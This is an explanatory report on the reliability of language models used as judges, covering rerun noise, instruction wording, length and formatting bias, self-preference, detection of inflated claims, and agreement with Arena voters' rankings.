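Rerunning the judge with nothing changed altered many outcomes. The default package scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in its three runs, but any two runs disagreed on 21.2% of prompts on average. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moving away from it between the first two runs. The 21.2% rate is well above the 0.1% to 9.7% that Ayyagari found at temperature 0. Part of the gap probably comes from the evenly matched systems and the use of two judge calls for each outcome.

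A shift of about one point was still enough to change the model's leaderboard rank. Yorke combined each default run with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Several neighbouring models were within about two points of each other.

### What each package changed

Asking the judge for the label alone had by far the largest effect. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Compared with the default, the verdict changed from a win to a tie on 31.4% of prompts, from a tie to a win on 6.2%, and from one winner to the other on 4.0%. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, moving it from slightly ahead to slightly behind.

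The label-only judge was also much more repeatable, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. A judge that calls every close comparison a tie is consistent but of little help in choosing between two reports, so repeatability alone doesn't make the label-only judge better. Its greater consistency also contributes to the 28.2 points. Suppose one package picks A 70% of the time on an item and the other always picks A. The two disagree on 30% of runs, while two runs of the same package disagree 42% of the time for the first and never for the second, an average of 21%. The extra change is therefore 9 points, although both packages favour A.

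The accuracy-first criteria produced 6.7 points of extra change while the score barely moved, so checking only the score would have missed it. We can't tell whether the new verdicts were better, since most of the prompts had no checkable answer. One exception was a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. In an earlier run in May, the judge decisively preferred GPT-4.1 mini's program under the default instruction and preferred o3-mini's under the accuracy-first instruction. But when Yorke repeated the run in August, the verdict under the default instruction reversed, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria.

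The coding description's extra change on the coding prompts was 2.2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the mathematics prompts, which it described wrongly, the extra change was 5.5 points.

Each package changes several things at once, so the results don't measure the effect of any one sentence. The default instruction tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes. The label-only version drops all of this as well as the explanation. The accuracy-first version also drops the judge's own answer and the criteria of concision and creativity, and it adds a safety criterion.

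The combined packages suggest that the missing reasoning contributes more to the ties than the missing answer does. With accuracy-first criteria, the judge never writes its own answer, so the label-only version mainly removes the analysis before the verdict. Ties still rose from 21.1% to 52.7%. This is consistent with the 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which asking GPT-4 to explain before scoring raised its accuracy.

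Near-ties changed most often when the default judge was rerun with the same instructions. It changed 43% of outcomes where the average verdict in a separate run had been zero, but only about 5% where the preference had been strongest. Averaged over the seven alternative packages, changing the instructions added a further 19 percentage points of change at a margin of zero, 23 at a margin of 1, and 10 at the largest margin, 2. A small offset from the wording would affect only near-ties, so the packages had a larger effect than that. The increase was probably greatest at a margin of 1 because slight preferences became ties when the judge returned only a label.

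### Rating scales and prompt detail

The rating scale, which is also part of the output format, can change a judge's scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, then converted the scores to a 1-to-7 range. Changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Such large shifts were unusual, and the typical judge's average was within 0.11 points of the human average.

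The same judges also marked 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. More detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but lowered "leniency", the share of a judge's mistakes that involve accepting a wrong answer, by 28.9 points. At 96.5% accuracy a judge makes about 21 mistakes in 600, so 28.9 points corresponds to roughly six answers. Accuracy may also be overstated, because the labels treated as correct for 553 of the 600 answers came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. The study compared designs but did not rerun any of them unchanged.

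In an older experiment by Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a model rated the same text for sexism at an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. But A stood for the most sexist end, so the order of the scale changed along with its symbols. This experiment also had no rerun for comparison.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, compared prompt changes with a measure of noise. For one combination of judge and system, changing the prompt format moved the judge's alignment score by more than 5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. The size of the format effect varied between combinations, and on hard queries its direction could also change. The paper treats 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between runs. That limit can apply only to the average over 3,771 records,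 since Yorke's score moved by only about a point even though a fifth of the individual outcomes changed.

### Testing models of wording effects

Feng and colleagues use a statistical model to separate the effects of wording, answer order and random variation between calls. To test it, they gave a judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true wording effect was zero. The cruder measure described earlier gave an effect of 0.041, while the corrected one gave −0.005.

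The correction can also change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. On the cruder measure, Qwen3.6 scored higher than Gemma 3, with 0.025 to Gemma 3's 0.019. After correction, Qwen3.6 scored 0.005 and Gemma 3 scored 0.018. A lower temperature again made verdicts more dependent on wording with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and with new items and new wordings.

With Qwen3.6 as the judge at temperature 0, answer order caused about three times as much variation as the wording of the instruction did. A team using this judge would gain more from swapping the answers than from rewording the instruction.

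Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use a related model to identify items that a panel of judges is likely to get wrong. Their risk score combines how divided the panel is, how far individual judges depart from what the others predict, and how much verdicts change when conditions change. The conditions include swapped answers, a stricter rubric and a rubric that puts evidence first, so they change the order and the criteria instead of paraphrasing the instructions.

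The score separated right from wrong panel verdicts better than simpler measures on all five benchmarks. But only two included changed rubrics, and their test sets had 83 and 40 items. The improvements on those two were smaller than the usual variation between trials. The model also assumes that a changed rubric moves a judge's log-odds by the same amount on every item. Such a shift changes the probability most when the judge is near 50%, so the third signal partly repeats the first. It can't detect when an unsupported claim in a report makes a stricter rubric matter for that report.

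### Averaging over several wordings

If no single wording is right, a natural remedy is to use several and combine the verdicts. In the model from the theory section, each wording adds its own offset to the margin. If these offsets vary independently around zero with a typical size of 0.4, the average of five has a typical size of 0.4/√5, or 0.18, so the choice of wording matters only for closer comparisons. As with repeat runs, averaging does not remove a bias that all the wordings share.

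Subasic and colleagues found that combining five wordings made results considerably more stable. Stability means agreement between sets of ratings, not accuracy. A selective version kept 86% of that stability with about twice as many calls as a single wording, instead of five times as many.

Evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Feng and colleagues compared a single call with a vote over four calls (two wordings, each in both answer orders). Across eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule, on 120 new items, always voting was about 2.5 points less accurate than always making one call. One reason is that a judge that chooses by position splits its votes two to two. Some of the tie rules counted this as no decision, and therefore as a failure to pick the right answer.

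The measured effect of temperature depended heavily on how the rule treated ties. When the team lowered Qwen3.6's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of two-against-two ties rose from 19% to 39%. With the same votes, accuracy appeared to fall by 1.9 points when the rule left ties undecided and to rise by 8.0 points when it settled them with a coin toss. Anyone who combines wordings should therefore choose how to treat ties in advance and report it.

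Averaging results across wordings is appropriate only when the wordings are true paraphrases. A vote that mixes accuracy-first instructions with instructions that reward clarity blends two criteria, and the user may have wanted only one. Averaging also uses many more tokens when the reports are long. Judging two 9,000-token reports with five wordings in both orders takes ten calls and about 180,000 input tokens, compared with 36,000 for one wording in both orders.

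Both main studies used items much shorter than a research report. JudgeSense contains single statements, summaries, passages and chat answers, and Arena-Hard contains answers to coding and mathematics prompts. Rewording the instructions could have a larger or smaller effect on full reports. A team can test this on its own reports by judging each pair with two paraphrases of the instructions, running each paraphrase twice in each order. This takes eight calls per pair and, with enough pairs, separates the effect of wording from the effects of order and chance.

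## Experiments on length, style and the judge's own writing

To test whether a judge rewards length, formatting or a familiar style, researchers have to change the answers or compare answers that differ in these ways. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instruction isn't enough, because the text of the answers stays the same.

### Planting a change in one answer

The most direct method is to change a feature that shouldn't matter, keep the content the same and check whether the verdict changes. In the bus example, a researcher could add 500 words of repetition to the report that recommends buying the whole fleet. If the judge preferred the report recommending a phased approach before and now prefers the padded one, the padding is the likely cause, provided that rerunning the original comparison doesn't produce the same switch.

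In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design to test for 12 biases. Seven concern the answers: their order, length, emotional tone, fake citations, faulty reasoning behind a correct result, whether the judge wrote them, and whether they revise an earlier draft. The other five concern what the prompt adds: the names of the models, the supposed identity of an answer's author, irrelevant details about the author, a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a request to reason step by step. GPT-4o made the edits. The team also reran each unedited pair to measure noise.

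The six judges, which included ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so these averages describe older models:

| Planted change | Same verdict after the change | Same verdict on a plain rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 92% | 99% | 7 points |
| Fake citation | 79% | 90% | 11 points |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 69% | 90% | 21 points |
| Emotional tone | 69% | 99% | 30 points |

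Individual judges varied widely around these averages. A fake citation changed 34% of ChatGPT's verdicts, compared with 9% on a rerun. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 15% and 14%, so the citation had almost no effect beyond noise. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did. When ranking research reports, a judge that can't open the sources may reward a report for having more of them.

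These figures count every changed verdict, whichever answer gained. When the team lengthened answers without improving them, some judges favoured the longer answer more and others favoured it less. The edits may also affect quality. One example is a sum rewritten in a frustrated tone, with a remark about the cruelty of reality, which a sensible reader might well mark down.

### Adjusting win rates for length

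Length bias can also be removed after the judging, with statistics. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this model to existing verdicts:

P(system beats baseline) = logistic(system term + length term + question term),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The system term stands for overall quality, and the question term allows for some questions suiting the baseline better than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off, since the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

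Suppose the system term is 0.2, the length term is usually 0.6, and the question term is zero. The system's raw win rate is then logistic(0.8), or 69%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(0.2), or 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling systems to be brief or detailed. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% when it was told to be brief to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, it rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 systems, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction, although the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

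The regression can't tell padding from useful detail, however. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both win rates with human preferences for GPT-4 answers written under different instructions:

| Instruction | Human win rate | Raw judge win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
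| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human one in all three cases. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* explains this by splitting a win rate into "desirability", such as correctness, and "information mass", the amount of information, which grows with length. People value information too, so removing the whole effect of length removes something they want. The paper instead compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, which brought the judge's win rate within about a point of the human one.

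The correction by Dubois and colleagues may still suit a leaderboard where some developers have tuned their systems to write long answers. It is riskier when the longer answers also contain more information.

### Has length bias faded?

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts. For each of their 21 judges, they correlated the verdict with the length of answer A minus the length of answer B, and every correlation was below 0.011. They concluded that length bias has shrunk substantially, but warned that they had used only one instruction and one measure.

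The human votes on MT-Bench are harder to separate from length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The best predictor picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of pairs. The judges agree with people on up to 85% of the pairs that have a human winner.

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 such pairs, slightly more than the predictor's success rate suggests. A judge that agrees with them on 85 pairs must choose the longer answer at least 70 − 15 = 55 times, even if every error favours the shorter answer. If its errors are unrelated to length, it chooses the longer answer 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 30 = 64 times.

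If the length gaps follow a bell curve and their size doesn't affect the verdict, choosing the longer answer 64 times out of 100 gives a correlation of about 0.22, and choosing it 55 times gives 0.08. A correlation of 0.011 corresponds to only 50.7 times out of 100. If people chose the longer answer 67 times instead of 70, the judge's minimum falls to 52, which still gives a correlation of 0.03.

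All three findings can hold for the same pairs, but only in special circumstances. For example, the judge could choose the longer answer in 64 of 100 pairs and still have a correlation of zero if the average length gap were 1.8 times as large in the 36 pairs where it chose the shorter answer. Pairs that people called ties could also offset the effect, because the 85% figure leaves them out. Either is unlikely to happen for all the strongest judges.

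The correlations are also suspiciously small. If length and verdict were unrelated, chance would typically produce a correlation about 0.02 away from zero with 2,391 comparisons, yet 18 of the 21 are below 0.005.

One possible cause is how the calculation combines the two orders. Suppose a judge prefers an answer that is 200 words longer than the other. Its verdict is A when that answer comes first and B when it comes second. If the program records the length difference as +200 both times, the two verdicts cancel out, and any judge that picks the same answer in both orders gets a correlation near zero, however strongly it favours length. It is unclear from the published definition whether the lengths were swapped along with the answers.

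Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the models that Norman and colleagues used and got different results with controlled pairs of answers. One set had 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and a longer one (178 words on average) meant to elaborate without adding facts. Another set had 25 pairs, each with a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. In the table, a lean is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other.

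| Judge | Length correlation, MT-Bench | Lean towards the longer answer | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Lean towards formatted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +44 points | 88% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +40 points | 100% | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +24 points | 100% | +72 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −4 points | 96% | +10 points |
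| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −12 points | 100% | +68 points |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers despite their tiny correlations on MT-Bench. The test used only 50 pairs, so GPT-4o and Claude may have no real preference for either length. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o's lean to +26 points, so its neutrality depended on the prompt. Soumik didn't have people check that the two versions were equally good, so some of the longer answers may have been slightly better. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that length bias has disappeared.

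Longer answers are often better, so a judge can pick them often without being biased. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) therefore measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is longer minus its accuracy when the right answer is shorter. By this measure, a judge that is right 85% of the time in both cases has no length bias, even if it picks the longer answer 64% of the time.

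Other studies compare the judge's preference for longer answers with that of human raters. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, people favoured longer responses by 12.9 points and judges by 17.3, so people shared most of the judges' preference. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about software code, judges scored longer answers higher relative to human scores, but length explained only 3% of the variation in the difference between judge and human scores.

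### Length and completeness in long answers

In the bus example, the phased report is 500 words longer partly because it covers the power grid. Correcting for length would take away some of the credit the report gets for that section. Unlike the answer to a question that needs one fact, a report on a complicated decision has no natural length, because there is nearly always another relevant point to add.

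Human raters face the same difficulty. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs written to different levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The team then regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones. In 300 matched judgments by 12 people, the share preferring the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Length bias could explain the drop, but the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

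Judges show a similar pattern in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of medical questions, and up to 3 places higher on a set of longer conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for each answer's author and position. It didn't hold the content fixed, so extra information could account for some of the gain.

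Even padding a single sentence without changing its content is difficult. When Chen and colleagues had a model do this, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add claims. In 31 of 46 cases, a majority of human annotators thought the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. Automatic filtering reduced this to 5, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely counts as a new claim.

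A fairer test for long reports would compare a report with two edited copies, one with a necessary section removed and one with a section repeated in different words. A good judge should prefer the original to both.

### Formatting

The last column of the table comes from 50 pairs in which Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a way of adding headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik tested each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version, and for every judge except Llama, formatting had a larger effect than length.

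Formatting can make an answer easier to use, so Soumik also asked two people to choose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because Soumik was one of the two people and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference was strongest for factual and mathematical answers and weakest for creative writing, which suggests that they respond partly to how useful the formatting is.

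People's votes also correlate with an answer's style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French website where users compare models. Bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with votes, after allowing for length, other features and the model that wrote the answer. A judge that matches such votes may therefore favour the same style.

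### The judge's own writing

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model that writes better answers than other models should often prefer its own. Ye and colleagues addressed this by comparing the score a judge gave its own answers with the scores other models gave the same answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave its answers 6.98 on average, and the other models gave them 6.38. Five of the six judges scored their own answers higher than the other models did, while ChatGPT scored its own lower. However, a judge that gives everyone high scores would also appear to prefer its own answers on this test.

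Comparing several judges on several models' answers removes general leniency. Take these invented average scores:

| | Answers from model J | Answers from model K |
|---|---|---|
| Judge J | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge K | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Judge J scores everything higher than judge K, but that cancels out when we look at the gap between the two models' scores. J scores its own answers 1 point above K's, while K scores J's answers 0.5 points above its own. The 0.5-point difference between these gaps could come from J favouring itself, K favouring itself, or both. Separating these requires a neutral judge or a human standard. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this kind of crossed design to families of models, since a judge may also favour models from the same maker.

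*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an outside "gold" judgment of quality from the score a judge gives its own answer. The difference is only as reliable as the gold judgment, and a judge's leniency toward all answers can still inflate it.

On difficult questions, a judge that gets the answer wrong may also fail to recognise the right one, so it can vote for its own wrong answer without favouring its own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers by a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

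Judges might also favour their own writing because it is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among texts with equally low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted on coding problems. In the most familiar quarter of texts, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. For code that judges recognised as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

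*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that familiarity explains only part of a judge's preferences. Its judges compared answers in different languages, and their preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4. Familiarity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

Some apparent self-preference disappears under stricter controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections made by themselves and by other models, which removed clues from writing style. They gave their own selections higher average scores, but the difference was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for quality and each judge's harshness. Labels naming the author still shifted the scores of identical material. In one comparison, a judge's own output averaged 5.16 when labelled as its own and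 4.60 when labelled as another model's. Hiding the systems' names avoids this effect.

Longer answers don't consistently make self-preference stronger. Self-preference grew with length on both the health and coding questions in the rubric study. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, it was weaker for longer answers on one set of medical questions and stronger for longer conversations on the other.

### Noticing when a claim changes

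Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges change their verdict when they should, because a judge that always answered A would pass every test that changes only an answer's length, tone or formatting.

The researchers edited scientific sentences in three ways. The first two made a sentence claim more than the evidence supported. Some edits widened the scope of a claim. In the bus example, "electric buses may cut costs on short routes" would become "electric buses may cut costs on all routes". Others made the claim stronger, for instance by turning "may cut costs" into "cut costs". A third group changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses.

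Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The team kept 246 edits that a majority said inflated the claim and 96 that a majority said did not. Seven judges, most of them small models, graded the sentences. The team set a cutoff for each judge so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 32% of the edits that inflated a claim. They detected 38% of the changes in scope and 26% of the changes in strength. They detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best overall, with 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9%.

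For someone comparing research reports, these misses may matter more than a bias towards length. A report that drops the word "may" throughout looks almost the same as a careful one but is less accurate. Larger judges might detect more of these changes, but the judges tested here were given one sentence at a time with its evidence, and a changed word is probably easier to miss in a report of 9,000 tokens.

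The paper's abstract also states that prompting for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but its results section lists those effects as not yet measured.

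## Comparisons with ordinary users' votes

Controlled experiments can show that order, wording or style affects a language model's rankings, but not whether those rankings match people's preferences. The largest set of human preferences for checking this comes from public websites where visitors compare two answers.

### What one vote records

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, vote between two models and learn the models' names only after voting (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Researchers call each comparison a battle. Voters need no expertise and aren't asked to check facts, and each battle normally gets one vote. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

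A judge that matches these votes can predict which answer a visitor will like, which is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for the public. But the match is weak evidence that the judge recognises correct answers. In the bus example, a visitor who skims both reports might prefer the better organised one and never notice that it leaves out the power grid. Length and formatting also affect votes, and LMArena's ranking changed when it controlled for them in 2024. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference.

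Comparing a judge with single votes also limits how high agreement can go. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports 66% agreement between people on AlpacaFarm, an older preference dataset. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, 66% agreement would mean that about 78% of them preferred the more popular answer, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would then match only about 78% of single votes.

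### Five judges on 4,000 battles

Han and Kim tested judges against ordinary users' votes in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They preregistered the study, fixing the sample, instruction, hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts they would report. Based on earlier work, they predicted low agreement on single battles (median kappa below 0.6) but stable rankings (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).

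The 4,000 battles date from April to July 2025 and cover nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Han and Kim kept only battles with a single question, a vote for one of the two answers, and at most 6,000 tokens across the question and both answers. Each judge compared the answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | System pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 | Same outcome in both answer orders |
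|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67, so the rankings were less stable than predicted. Leaving out Luna raises the median tau only to 0.78.

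The kappas understate how well the judges matched the voters, because the sample contains no human ties and every tie that a judge called therefore counted as a disagreement. If the two labels were equally common, each judge's kappa and tie rate imply that Flash-Lite matched the voter on about 70% of the battles where it named a winner, and Luna on about 54%. GPT-4 matched 87% of a sample of Arena votes in 2023. That figure may be higher because the systems of that time differed more in quality.

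The two small judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched voters' choices better than the larger Opus and Sonnet did, although Opus was the least affected by the order of the answers. This doesn't show that the small judges were more often right. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. The judges' settings also differed. Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly, while Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor result.

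### Why two small judges did so well

Part of the explanation may be which companies' systems each judge favoured. Han and Kim compared each judge's average score for each company's systems with the voters' score. A difference of +10 means the judge gave those systems a win rate 10 points higher than voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
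| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

Self-preference can't explain the whole pattern, because Anthropic's Haiku marked Anthropic's systems down, and OpenAI's Luna favoured them more than Anthropic's own judges did.

Voters put four systems from Google and OpenAI at the top and three from Anthropic at the bottom. The biases of Haiku and Flash-Lite therefore matched the voters' ranking and widened the existing gaps between systems, while Luna's bias ran the other way and reversed many of them. If voters had ranked Anthropic's systems first, the same biases could have made Haiku and Flash-Lite agree poorly with voters and Luna agree well. A judge with a high tau on one set of systems may therefore not have a high tau on another.

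The same biases could explain why the small judges needed so few verdicts. Han and Kim measured how many verdicts a judge needs before at least 95% of random samples favour the system that voters preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached that level with 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, whereas eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Han and Kim conclude that the judges' verdicts are less noisy than individual votes. But a judge that exaggerates the gap between two systems would also need fewer verdicts to show it, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

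With nine systems, tau can't distinguish biased errors from random ones. Every judge's observed tau was within the range that random errors at the same rate could produce. The evidence for bias comes from the differences between companies.

### Confirming a result with a second maker's judge

People without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check on the 23 pairs of systems where the votes showed a statistically clear winner. They used the cheapest judge from each of three companies. They counted how often one judge, or two judges together, reached a clear conclusion and how often that conclusion matched the voters'.

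| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Conclusions matching voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Luna | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 (88%) |

On average, 80% of the conclusions from a single judge matched the voters', compared with 90% of those confirmed by a second judge. The whole improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree made no difference, because both were wrong about the same pair.

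Using Luna to confirm Haiku's conclusions gave worse results than using Haiku alone. The number of conclusions fell from 23 to 8, or 35% of the comparisons, and the share that matched voters fell from 96% to 88%. Without human votes, a user couldn't have known which of the two judges was the poor one. Disagreement from a second judge can reveal a possible problem, but its agreement doesn't prove that the result is correct.

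This finding depends heavily on Luna. The registered design also included a sixth judge, an open-weight model from a fourth organisation, which would have added three combinations. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, and say they did so because they didn't open another hosting account. With only three judges left in this test, one unusual judge could decide the outcome.

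### Shared judge bias or noisy voters

Judges often disagree with the voter on the same battles. All three cheap judges named a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these all three chose the answer the voter had rejected. If their disagreements with the voter had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%.

Arena published its own analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, on 30 September 2026. Its main finding is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. According to Han and Kim, the Arena team had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026, and the models agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

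One explanation is that the judges share a bias, for example because they learned from similar data and all like a certain style. The other is that votes are noisy. If a visitor clicks on the worse answer, every competent judge will disagree with that vote, even if the judges share no bias. The next table uses invented error rates and three equally good judges to show that either shared bias or noisy votes can produce numbers close to Han and Kim's.

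| | All three judges disagree with the voter | Expected if disagreements were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy voters: they pick the worse answer 25% of the time, and each judge independently errs 15% of the time | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Shared bias: voters are always right, all judges err together on 15% of battles, and each independently errs on 21% of the rest | 15.8% | 3.5% |
| Observed | 15.8% | 3.5% |

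Collecting more votes on the same answers would distinguish the noisy-voter example from the shared-bias example. All three judges disagreed with the voter on about 370 battles. If ten more people voted on each, about three quarters of the new votes would match the judges' choice in the noisy-voter example. In the shared-bias example, the new votes would match the original voter's choice. An even split would suggest that people want different things, rather than that the voter made an error or the judges were biased. LMArena describes preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex", so people would probably split this way on some battles.

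More votes would still not show whether the popular answer is correct, since many visitors might like the same wrong answer because it sounds confident. Checking correctness would require questions with known answers or assessments by experts.

The evidence supports both readings. Han and Kim point out that their three cheap judges shared only one wrong conclusion about systems, as we would expect if most of the disagreement came from individual voters and averaged out. However, a shared bias would also average out if it favoured a style that all nine systems used about equally often. People are certainly inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* applied its swap test to human raters and found that they contradicted themselves on up to 33% of difficult pairs. A careful comparison took 7 to 10 minutes, which is probably longer than most website visitors spend.

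Weak judging ability doesn't explain the low agreement either. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the model Kimi-K3's best score was 93.5% on JudgeBench, where the correct answer is known, but 62.4% on Arena-Expert, which uses expert-level Arena prompts.

Noise in the votes can't fully explain why the judges disagree with voters. Arena trained a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, on millions of votes. It predicts voters' choices 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models used as judges. Random clicks are unpredictable, so the reward model must have learned a pattern in voters' choices that the judges miss or weigh differently. That pattern could be a preference for useful answers or for attractive formatting.

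### Studies that found stable rankings

Han and Kim took their prediction of stable rankings from two earlier studies. They report that Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 48 judging set-ups in *JuStRank* against a leaderboard built from human votes, and found that a set-up's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality on rankings. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao and colleagues compared 12 judges' rankings of 18 systems with Chatbot Arena's and reached a similar conclusion.

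The best result in the Gao study was a tau of 0.87, from GPT-4o scoring answers to the Arena-Hard prompts one at a time. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached about the same level, 0.89, in the Han and Kim study. The weaker judges in the Gao study also did badly. With pairwise comparison on Arena-Hard, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.28 for Llama-2-7B. Both studies found that good rankings are possible but depend on the judge. They differ mainly on large, recent judges, which did well in the Gao study and only moderately in the Han and Kim study.

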